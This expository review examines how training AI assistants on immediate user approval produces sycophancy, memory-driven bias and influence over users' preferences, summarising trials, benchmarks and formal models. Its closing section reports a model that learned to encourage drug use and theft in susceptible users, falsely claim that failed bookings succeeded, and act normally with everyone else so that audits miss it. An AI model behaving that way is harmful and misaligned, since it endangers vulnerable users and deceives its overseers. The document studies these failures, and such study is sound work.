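Here N is the number of steps the evaluator sees, γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the limit falls from 9 with no hindsight to about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. But the proof assumes that the evaluator observes outcomes correctly, and simulations tend to become less accurate as they run longer.

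*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews these limits. Most user simulators cover only a few sessions, and over longer periods they drift into unrealistic scenarios. It is also hard to keep a simulated character consistent while letting that character's life change, and simulators can fall back on stereotypes. A simulator can't reveal a kind of harm that is missing from its training data, so a simulated Ana won't show what two years of gentle comments do to a writer if nobody has yet recorded it.

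### What happens when people use an assistant for weeks?

Trials with real people avoid these problems. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". A more relationship-seeking model would, for example, express emotions and show a personal interest in the user. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

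At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale of 100. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grown to like the others. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. A developer who collected reactions for longer would therefore have corrected much of the initial error. This is a reason to be less pessimistic about momentary reactions when the error comes from novelty that fades with time.

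Signs of attachment didn't fade in the same way. Users of the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this sadness grew over the month. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. In 23% of participants, desire for the assistant grew while liking for it fell, a pattern close to the one Kleinberg and colleagues model. A developer who measured demand would have chosen the warm versions, even though they had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after four weeks and people found them no more useful.

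In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested flattery over a similar period. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version.

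Participants found the sycophantic version more helpful than the neutral one, felt better after talking to it, and were more inclined to act on its advice. By the end they were nearly as willing to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. But they were less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a random member of the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random member of the sycophantic group about 56% of the time.

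Several feared harms did not appear. Participants with the sycophantic version spent as much time with other people as those with the neutral one, they were no less humble about their own views, and their general mood was no different. The social satisfaction result needs repeating because the researchers had listed it in advance as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. The effect may also be smaller in everyday use, since they chose topics on which flattery could do real harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

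In a separate study, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

Whether people follow advice is a more demanding test than whether they return for more, because following it shows that they took it seriously. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had a representative sample of British people talk to GPT-4o. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* adds that about 60% followed advice even on severe personal issues. It also reports that the researchers asked about well-being straight after the conversation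 and again two weeks later.

According to a summary of *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), the advice produced no significant long-term gain in well-being compared with casual conversation. Three in four people followed the advice, and an assistant that treated each followed suggestion as a success would have counted all of them as successes. However, two weeks is a short time for career advice to pay off, and good advice on one problem may barely affect overall well-being. The result shows that following advice is weak evidence of benefit, but it does not show that the advice was bad.

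The amount of use is harder to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open topics. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but so did time spent with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers can't rule out other causes for these changes, such as the season.

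People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the study, even after accounting for their loneliness and dependence at the start. Heavy use may be harmful, or people who were having a bad month may have used ChatGPT more. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because participants chose how long to use it. Participants who used voice were slightly less lonely and dependent than those who used text, but these advantages shrank among heavy users.

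None of these trials was mainly about personalisation, although Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model that remembered earlier conversations. Those participants clearly noticed the memory and saw the model as slightly more of a friend, but the memory didn't affect how much they liked the model or their health. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied personalisation directly with 992 people, who sought relationship advice on five consecutive days. The assistant remembered earlier sessions, used a survey about the person, or did neither. People's views of its competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly because they kept using it, whether or not it was personalised. Personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information.

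These results are mildly reassuring about memory, but the assistants only remembered facts about people. They were not trained on each person's approval, so they had little opportunity to learn what kind of flattery works on each person. The longest trial lasted four weeks, while Ana's history with her assistant covers six months.

### Proposals for a longer horizon

Denton and colleagues call the narrow focus on immediate preferences in training "alignment myopia". They want developers to consider how repeated use affects people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of control over their lives. They think replacing user ratings with written principles, as some companies do, doesn't solve the problem, because responses are still mostly judged one at a time during training. They would keep immediate usefulness as one goal among several, and have developers state whose welfare they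 are pursuing, over what period and by which values.

In their August 2026 paper, Anderson and colleagues propose that every major provider offer an optional mode aimed at long-term well-being. Users would pick a role for the assistant: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. Those who agreed would answer follow-up questions days or weeks later. Developers would first use the answers to test the assistant, and would train on them only after showing that the answers measure something real.

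They describe three training signals, ordered from the fewest resources required to the most. The first is a score for each response, based on features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as keeping sympathy separate from endorsement. The second comes from a model trained to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. The third is a comparison of whole conversations by how people later feel about them, for example preferring those that led to less regret.

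The prediction model would help because it gives feedback long before the outcome arrives. Anderson and colleagues suggest a technique called potential-based shaping, which adds to each response's reward

γ × (predicted outcome after the response) - (predicted outcome before it)

If γ is 1 and a comment raises the predicted chance of a good outcome for Ana from 0.4 to 0.6, the assistant receives a reward of 0.2. If the next comment brings the prediction back to 0.4, the assistant loses that 0.2, so it can't accumulate reward by repeatedly lowering and raising the prediction. The technique spreads a late reward over earlier steps without changing which behaviour is best, but someone still has to decide what counts as a good outcome.

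In the other August paper, Mitchell and colleagues ask for better measures of how users change, collections of conversations that span months, and training methods that use both. In their example, a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be curious about the topic, but ten mentions spread over ten weekly sessions may be a sign of serious trouble. The amount of text is similar, so a system has to keep track of dates to tell the difference. They also suggest that an assistant could change its behaviour during use when a measure of user change passes a threshold, instead of waiting for the next round of training.

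### Delay, attribution and cost

Outcomes often arrive too late to use. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their studies between January and April 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Denton and colleagues say that such evidence usually appears after developers have finished a model and rarely influences how they train the next one. Ana's assistant has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a magazine takes two months to reply about the essay Ana submitted in early March, the assistant has to write its comments for March and April before it can learn anything from the reply.

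When an outcome does arrive, its cause is hard to identify. Ana might receive seven comments on an essay, ignore four, and then submit it to an editor who has just lost half of the magazine's budget. Suppose candid comments raise the chance of acceptance from 20% to 30%, which would be a large benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 290 essays with candid comments and 290 with gentle ones. At twelve essays a year, Ana would take about 48 years to write them.

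The developer could pool results from many writers, but would then learn what helps the average writer rather than Ana in particular. Using data from users similar to Ana would reduce this problem, but the developer would need their later outcomes too. People who answer a follow-up may also differ from those who don't.

Trials are also expensive. Akbulut and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour, plus a $4 bonus. At typical session lengths, that comes to about $56 for each person who completed the study, or about $55,000 for 992 people. This paid for five days of evidence about three designs. A developer who compares dozens of versions before each release can't run a six-month trial of every one.

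Follow-ups also require people to reveal how their relationships, health or careers turned out. Anderson and colleagues accept that this information is sensitive and noisy, and propose to collect as little of it as possible, with consent. They argue that companies already train on measures such as engagement without anyone checking how this affects people's lives. Some critics consider the whole aim paternalistic, and judging responses over a longer period may give a system more incentive to change what users want. Later sections discuss both concerns.

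Developers still need late outcomes to check that the signals that are easier to collect predict them. But a developer could check a signal in one large trial and then use it in many versions of an assistant, at least until the assistant learned to produce the signal without the benefit it was meant to predict. In Ana's case, the assistant could ask her in May what she now thinks of the comment it wrote in March, and store her answer with the thanks she gave at the time. Her answer would cover only one essay, and she might blame the comment for an editor's arbitrary decision, but she would have to answer only one question.

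## Fitting the style of an answer and fitting its content

The comment Ana received in March was warm but didn't mention the gap in her argument. The warmth did her no harm, but the omission may have led to her rejection. To learn the right lesson from her thanks, an assistant has to distinguish the style of an answer from its content.

The form of an answer is its length, tone, order and level of difficulty. Its relevance is how well its examples and assumptions match the user's circumstances, constraints and goals. Its substance is what it claims, including facts, verdicts and advice.

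| Question | Form | Relevance | Substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vegetarian asks for recipes | Short numbered steps | Dishes without meat | How long the beans must boil to be safe |
| A believer asks about a doctrine | A respectful tone and familiar terms | The teaching of her own church | What that church teaches, and when it began to |
| Ana asks whether her draft is good | Brief and kindly worded | The magazine she is writing for | Whether the argument has a gap |

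A rough test is to imagine someone else asking the same question with the same goal in the same circumstances. The answer may be worded differently for that person, but it should make the same claims. If the vegetarian asks whether a diet without meat supplies enough iron, she should get the same facts as a butcher who asks the same thing. Even the right recipe for her depends on who will eat it, since she may be cooking for guests who want meat.

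The believer's question is harder because it can mean two things. If a Catholic asks what happens to the bread at Mass, she probably wants the Catholic teaching, and the assistant can explain it without a disclaimer in every sentence. If she asks whether the teaching is true, the assistant should describe the disagreement the same way it would to an atheist, though it might spend longer on the arguments she hasn't heard.

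Whether a draft is good also depends on its purpose. A draft can be good enough to show a friend but not good enough to submit, so the verdict should change if Ana says she is about to submit it, but not because she sounds hopeful.

Advice legitimately depends on what the user wants, and decision theory shows where those wants belong:

value of an option = sum over outcomes of (probability × how much the user values the outcome)

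An assistant should use a user's preferences to decide how much each outcome is worth to her, not how likely it is. Suppose Ana's draft has a 10% chance of acceptance, and she values acceptance at 10 and rejection at -2. Submitting it now is worth 0.1 × 10 - 0.9 × 2 = -0.8, so she should revise first. If she minds rejection less and values it at -1, submitting is worth 0.1, and the assistant has a good reason to advise it. An assistant could also justify submitting by telling her that her chances are 20%, which makes submitting worth 0.4 with rejection still at -2, but that would mislead her.

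### When gentleness removes the criticism

Suppose Ana asks for gentler comments on her draft. The assistant can write "the conclusion needs one more step" instead of "the argument fails", and she still learns about the gap. If it writes the even gentler "you might look at the third paragraph again", she could think the problem is the commas. If she also wants only two points per comment and the draft has five faults, the assistant has to leave out three, and it may keep the two mildest to be gentle. Either change can alter the content while appearing to change only the style. The comment keeps its substance if Ana can name the most serious fault after reading it and knows how serious it is.

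A model can respond more warmly to a user without agreeing with them more. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, compared nine language models' responses with and without invented descriptions of the user. The descriptions generally made the models validate feelings more and hedge more, but the effect on substance depended on the model's role. When giving personal advice, models with a description were less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem and often used the user's traits to suggest a different one. On moral dilemmas, the descriptions didn't clearly change whether models accepted the framing or held the user responsible. In debates, the descriptions made models more open to the user's position. Over ten rounds, models abandoned their own position significantly more often when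 the opponent argued from invented personal experience.

Kelley and Riedl treat hedging, like empathy, as a matter of style. This is doubtful for comments on an essay, because the writer also learns from a hedge how sure the critic is.

### Two weeks of real conversations

Invented descriptions may not affect a model the way a real history does. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 38 students at American colleges to spend two weeks using a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an assistant. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. Their conversations averaged about 34,000 tokens and covered subjects from coursework and statistics to health and budgeting.

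The researchers distinguished two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery that protects the user's good opinion of themselves. Perspective sycophancy is reflecting the user's viewpoint excessively, which can happen without explicit agreement.

To measure agreement, they took ten conflicts from Reddit in which the community had judged the writer to be wrong, and rewrote them so that any student might have asked about them. Five models answered each one with no context, with a student's conversations, and with a memory profile that a language model had distilled from those conversations. A response counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o made this judgement and matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

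| Model | Sycophantic responses without context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

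The changes are regression estimates, so they suggest that Gemini's rate rose from 30% to roughly 75%. Surprisingly, a short profile had much more effect than the full conversations it came from. The profile may concentrate the personal details that lead the model to agree. But the researchers paired the profile with an instruction to personalise, and they suspect that the instruction mattered more than the information, though the experiment didn't test the two separately.

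Some of the effect did not depend on the user. When Jain and colleagues replaced the students' conversations with unrelated exchanges of the same length, about factual questions and writing tasks, agreement still rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. A long context may make these models less candid whatever it contains. Llama's figures are the least reliable, because it produced gibberish with 55% of the unrelated contexts and 38% of the real ones, and the researchers had to exclude those cases.

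Perspective sycophancy followed a different pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on subjects such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's conversations as context. The students then rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics on a four-point scale. Including the conversations did not by itself make a significant difference. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher than when it could infer nothing. GPT-4.1 Mini described the politics of 71% of students at least somewhat accurately, compared with 45% for Claude.

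A single explanation of this kind may be harmless. The question asked for one policy out of many, and a conservative student may find a conservative proposal more relevant. Over a year, however, the same choice could leave the student knowing only one side's proposals, even if every explanation was accurate. Repeatedly choosing examples for their relevance can change the substance of what a student learns, and a test of single responses wouldn't detect that change.

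The study was also limited to 38 students and a simple memory method, and commercial systems may build their profiles more carefully. The researchers expect longer histories to produce stronger effects, but two weeks of data can't confirm this.

### Misconceptions in memory

In *Recalling Too Well* (June 2026), Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues looked for the stage at which memory causes the harm. Their benchmark, Memory Influence on Sycophancy Tests (MIST), starts from 598 existing questions on science, medicine and morals. For each, a language model invents a misconception that would lead to a particular wrong answer. Two models then act out a conversation in which a user asserts the misconception and, in the standard version, an assistant politely corrects it. In one case, the user insists that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA, and the assistant explains that it pairs with thymine.

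Later, a model answers the original question using either the full conversation or the notes that a commercial memory system made from it. The researchers count how often the model switches to the answer that the misconception suggests, including only questions it answers correctly with no history. They tested three memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, with five models. The table gives the average across the models, with the range in brackets.

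| What the model sees | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 3.3% (1.5–5.7%) | 7.9% (1.6–16.2%) |
| Notes from Mem0 | 7.9% (4.3–14.4%) | 50.6% (40.2–69.8%) |
| Notes from MemOS | 5.7% (2.8–10.8%) | 39.3% (22.3–61.1%) |
| Notes from Zep | 7.2% (3.8–10.3%) | 20.6% (15.9–31.8%) |

GPT-5.2 answered 95% of moral questions correctly without any history, 90% with the full conversation, and 56% with Mem0. Guessing would give 50%. The increases on science questions were much smaller, and one model did slightly better with MemOS than with the full conversation.

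The researchers used moral dilemmas on which most people agree, so the expected answers are widely shared. The results still need careful interpretation, because a model that reads a note about the user's moral views just before a moral question might take the question to be about those views. Telling the model to answer as a neutral observer reduced the effect, which is consistent with this reading, but the effect remained large.

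The main cause seems to be what the notes leave out. Mem0 mostly recorded the user's claims and dropped the assistant's corrections. Its rate on moral questions was therefore almost the same whether the assistant had agreed with the user (43.7%) or firmly disagreed (42.1%). Zep retained more of the assistant's side, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant disagreed. Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9% when the user conceded the point during the conversation, but an assistant can't count on users to concede, because most people don't announce that they have changed their minds.

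Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies on Mem0, with GPT-5.2 answering the questions. They also checked whether each remedy harmed ordinary recall of facts.

| Remedy | Sycophancy, science | Sycophancy, moral | Accuracy on a recall test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warn the model that notes may contain opinions or errors | 2.4% | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Include the assistant's messages when making notes | 2.2% | 20.3% | 75.2% |
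| Replace the notes with a summary of the conversation | 1.3% | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Summaries worked best, but neither of the two stronger remedies is ready for use. To include the assistant's messages, the researchers relabelled them as the user's, so the notes often attributed both the mistake and its correction to the user. The summaries could not reconcile new information with old, and would probably accumulate contradictions over months. Even with summaries, GPT-5.2 gave in on moral questions about twice as often as with the full conversation.

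### Remembered facts in the wrong place

A true memory can also spoil an answer. Researchers call it over-personalisation when an assistant applies what it remembers where it doesn't belong.

This can happen with form alone. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave models users' preferences for tone and style and asked them to write to third parties such as tax officials and landlords' agents. Gemini 3 Pro applied 89% of the preferences that suited the letter and 86% of those that didn't. GPT-5.2 was more selective, at 87% and 41%. One model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Every model could recall all the preferences when asked, so the difficulty was deciding when to use them. The form that suits Ana depends on who will read the text, which for a letter is the recipient.

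*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough of these tests. It gave 18 models short lists of memories and measured two kinds of failure. In cross-domain leakage, a model uses a memory from one part of a user's life in an answer about an unrelated part, such as a detail about their schooling in an answer about their health. In memory-induced sycophancy, a user's stored belief or self-image biases an answer that should be neutral. Another 100 questions checked whether models used helpful memories.

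The median model failed on 53% of the leakage questions and about 97% of the sycophancy questions. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on both, at 4% and 59%, but it failed to make full use of helpful memories 23% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to make full use of them only 2% of the time, but it failed on 18% of the leakage questions and 87.5% of the sycophancy questions. Across models, skill at using helpful memories was only weakly related to misuse, so a model can in principle use helpful memories well and also avoid misuse.

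These rates overstate how often an ordinary question would go wrong. The researchers used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a failure if any one of three responses was bad. If responses failed independently, a rate of 53% would mean that about 22% of single responses were bad. The memories still caused many of the failures, since failures fell substantially when the researchers removed the memories or replaced them with another user's.

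In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found similar problems with systems that select memories for each question. Adding memory lowered the models' scores for appropriate responses by 26% to 61%. Memory systems retrieved something even when nothing was relevant, for instance when a user who liked cooking asked about internet protocols. More elaborate systems tended to do worse than simple retrieval. Memory also made answers to different questions more alike, a fault a user might notice only after weeks.

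### Can better design remove these effects?

Designers of memory systems can reply that these faults come from retrieval and prompting, not from long-term learning itself. Much of the evidence supports them. Bensal and colleagues conclude from their remedies that the added sycophancy is not inherent to memory. GPT-5.1 showed no significant increase in sycophancy with real users' histories. When Yoon and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro to apply only the preferences that suited the task, its misuse of preferences fell from 86% to 13%, while appropriate use fell only from 89% to 85%.

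Other fixes have had larger drawbacks. Pulipaka and colleagues showed models only memories that closely resembled the question. The strictest setting reduced average leakage from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but it raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. The system misused its memories less mainly because it rarely used them. When a second language model chose the memories instead, leakage fell to 31% and sycophancy hardly changed.

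Better retrieval also can't help when a model misuses the right memory. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested cases such as naming a capital, where the user's fondness for a city shouldn't affect the answer. Across three memory systems, 61% to 62% of errors came after the system had found the relevant memory. An instruction to use memory cautiously helped when memories conflicted with evidence, but it reduced performance by 13% to 21% on tasks that called for personalisation. Asking the model "Are you sure?" generally made performance worse.

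The fault may lie deeper than the prompt. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, compared a model's internal state with and without a user's history:

shift = state with the history - state without it

They found larger shifts when personalised answers were false than when they were true, and argue that the model's representations of preferences and facts overlap. One version of their remedy subtracts the shift whenever a detector estimates that the history is distorting a factual answer, so the model answers roughly as it would without the history. Their remedies raised the combined score on factual and personal questions by more than half on average. This is still a design fix, but it requires access to the model's internals, and they tested it only on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

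The designers' reply is therefore fairly strong for misplaced facts and remembered misconceptions, but weaker for Ana's case. If the assistant has correctly noted that she responds well to encouraging comments, it can retrieve that note at the right moment, when she asks about a draft, and follow it. Retrieval and prompting would both have worked, but the assistant's comment may still fail to mention the gap.

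The note is ambiguous because Ana's encouraging comments had both a warm tone and a favourable verdict. Suppose she scores them 2 points higher than cool, critical ones. The difference could come from the tone, the verdict, or both. If the two always occur together, the assistant can't tell how much each contributed, however often she thanks it. It can find out by sometimes writing a warm comment with a critical verdict. If that scores 1.5 points above a cool, critical one, the warm tone is worth 1.5 points and the favourable verdict 0.5. The assistant should then use the value for tone and ignore the value for the verdict. It still has to estimate both, because otherwise it would attribute to tone some of the approval that came from the verdict.

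An assistant could also judge Ana's draft before consulting its notes on her taste. Knowing only which magazine she has in mind, it would list the draft's faults in order of seriousness, then use the notes to decide how to word them. Jain and colleagues similarly suggest that models could detect sycophancy by comparing a response with one written without context. The comparison would show what the history added, but not any flattery the model would produce without it. Even without context, the models in their study found no fault with the user in 30% to 73% of responses about conflicts in which the Reddit community had always blamed the writer.

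## When the system changes the preferences it learns

Suppose that in January, Ana doesn't know whether she prefers praise or criticism of her drafts. The assistant praises them, she gets used to it, and by June she finds anything else discouraging. The assistant's note that she prefers praise now correctly predicts her reactions. But if the assistant had started with criticism, she might have come to prefer criticism just as firmly.

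Preference influence is a change in a user's preferences caused by the system's own responses. If a preference changes for outside reasons, such as a new job, the assistant only has to detect the change and adapt to it. But correctly predicting a preference that the assistant itself changed doesn't show that it served the user well, because it may have made its own prediction come true.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research suggesting that people form many of their preferences as they act and choose. After choosing between two things, people often come to value the chosen one more, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain, as Ana's was. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although both describe the same risk. An assistant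 that asks Ana whether she wants "encouraging" or "harsh" comments may already have pushed her towards the first.

### When influence starts to pay

Training can produce such influence without anyone intending it. Suppose response A earns a reward of 0.6 per exchange and leaves Ana's taste unchanged. Response B earns 0.5, but each use has a 0.2 chance of giving her a taste for B, after which B always earns 0.9. The chance that the taste hasn't formed after n uses is 0.8^n, and adding up the expected rewards gives

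total for B over n exchanges = 0.9n - 2(1 - 0.8^n)

| Exchanges | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.42 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.21 |
| 40 | 24.0 | 34.00 |

A earns more reward over three exchanges, but B earns more over four or more. The optimisation horizon is the number of exchanges whose rewards count in training. A longer horizon can correct some errors that come from relying on immediate approval, but here it also rewards the system for influencing the user's preferences.

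A system that can tell whether the taste has formed does better still, because it can try B once and return to A if the taste hasn't formed. Its expected total over three exchanges is 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.82, slightly more than the 1.8 from always using A. A good user model therefore makes influencing the user worthwhile over fewer exchanges.

These numbers don't show that Ana is worse off, because they would be the same whether B was flattery or detailed criticism that she learned to appreciate. By her original taste, ten uses of B are worth 5.0 and ten uses of A are worth 6.0. By her new taste, the value of B rises to 9.0 while A stays at 6.0. B's total of 7.21 combines judgements from both tastes, and it is higher than A's partly because using B changed her taste.

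### A model in which the user can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a formal treatment. Researchers usually describe a system's task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the user's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how the user evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and an action a can change θ as well as the situation s:

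P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

The main example is Bob, who doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories. He initially values seeing one at -100, but the first one turns him into a believer, who values each further one at 100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur would convert him, because it gets -100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three exchanges. The original Bob would want the system never to show him such material, even if he became a believer, while the converted Bob would want it to continue even if he stopped believing.

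Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, because no behavior is best under every reward function the user could come to have. Learning more about Bob wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, because in the model the system already has full information about both of his reward functions and what moves him from one to the other.

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how the user's cognitive states change over time with how they would have changed if the system had done nothing. They prove a general version of the toy result for a user with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be reversed. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. In the toy example, the average is 0.9 after the change and 0.6 without it.

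Shortening the horizon doesn't remove the problem. Clickbait gets a click immediately but erodes the user's trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step favors it. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A short horizon also rules out useful influence that takes time, such as teaching someone a difficult concept.

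### Eight definitions of alignment

If the user's preferences can change, a developer has to decide which of them should judge the system. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers:

| Definition | Which preferences judge the responses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the user has at each moment | Rewards the system for making users easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the user has at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to the influence |
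| Initial reward | Those the user has at the start | Can lock in old preferences, and can still change the user |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping users improve on that course, and can still change them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those of each moment, but the system must not alter their course | Often allows little except doing nothing |
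| Myopic reward | Those of the moment, for the next response only | Still allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and the system can still move the user away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those the user could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

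Recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to optimizing real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to optimizing final reward, because people judge a response after it may have persuaded them.

Judging everything by the user's initial preferences means the system gains nothing by making the user easier to please, but it can also preserve preferences the user would otherwise have questioned. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of Charlie, who at first endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot will keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would have come to question them. Retraining it periodically may not help, because by then Charlie may restate the views it has helped maintain.

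Serving a user's initial preferences can even require the system to change the user. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he rates every day of it at -10.

ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, is meant to avoid favoring one set of preferences over another. The system may influence users only if the result is at least as good as inaction by the standard of every set of preferences they could come to have. Among the policies that meet this condition, it picks one that no other policy beats by every standard at once. Bob's system could not act at all under this rule, because his two selves disagree about every conspiracy theory.

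The verdict also depends on what counts as inaction. In the toy example, if the alternative is no comment, worth 0, then B scores above 0 under both of Ana's tastes, so ParetoUD allows it. If the alternative is an ordinary assistant that always gives A, then B scores below A under her original taste, so ParetoUD rules it out. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define in practice. Nobody can observe how Ana's taste would have developed over the same six months without the assistant.

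A developer who accepts these imperfections can still limit the system's influence on users' preferences, but the system will then satisfy their current preferences less well. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) reports results for simulated users. One recommender scored 7.49 when judged by users' current preferences but -0.08 when judged by their initial ones. A penalty for shifting preferences lowered the first score to 5.28 and raised the second to 6.21. A company that measured only current reactions would see a drop of about 30% and might well remove the penalty.

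### Incentives that stay hidden until training changes

Training an assistant only on immediate reactions may not be enough to keep it from learning to change its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) explains why. A system that predicts clicks can improve its accuracy by learning to predict its users better or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. In the paper's terms, the incentive to change users is present if doing so would improve performance, but it is hidden if the learning algorithm would never discover it, however long it trained. Changing the algorithm can reveal the incentive even if the stated goal stays the same.

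They demonstrate this with a small game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the reward by 0.5 on the current move and raises it by 1 on the next. A learner trained to maximise only the current move's reward should never cooperate, and ordinary learners mostly didn't. They then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Many of the copies learned to cooperate. A copy that had cooperated on the previous move began the next one with an advantage, so the selection favoured it, even though each copy's training still rewarded only the current move.

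The same could happen with assistants. If a company trains ten versions on single exchanges and keeps the one that scores best after a month of live tests, it may be selecting the version that most changed what users want.

Krueger and colleagues propose rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner's investment benefits whichever learner comes next. Rotation worked well in the game but not in a simulated news service, where showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic and selection among copies made users' interests drift further and faster. Because the researchers built that drift into the simulation, the result shows that selection can amplify drift but is little evidence of how easily real readers change. Rotation would also be awkward for a personal assistant, which is meant to stay with the same person.

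### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns when it is trained to win users' approval. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. Some of these users were tempted by drugs or theft and liked being encouraged. Others wanted to book a trip and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed.

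Within a few rounds, the model encouraged drug use and theft and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. In the setting closest to preference influence, users were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time. Those who did it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic.

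The researchers then made only some of the tempted users susceptible, meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement while the others rewarded good advice. The users' background descriptions contained hints about who was gullible or dependent. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and to behave properly with everyone else. At that rate, an auditor who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model did no differently from the original.

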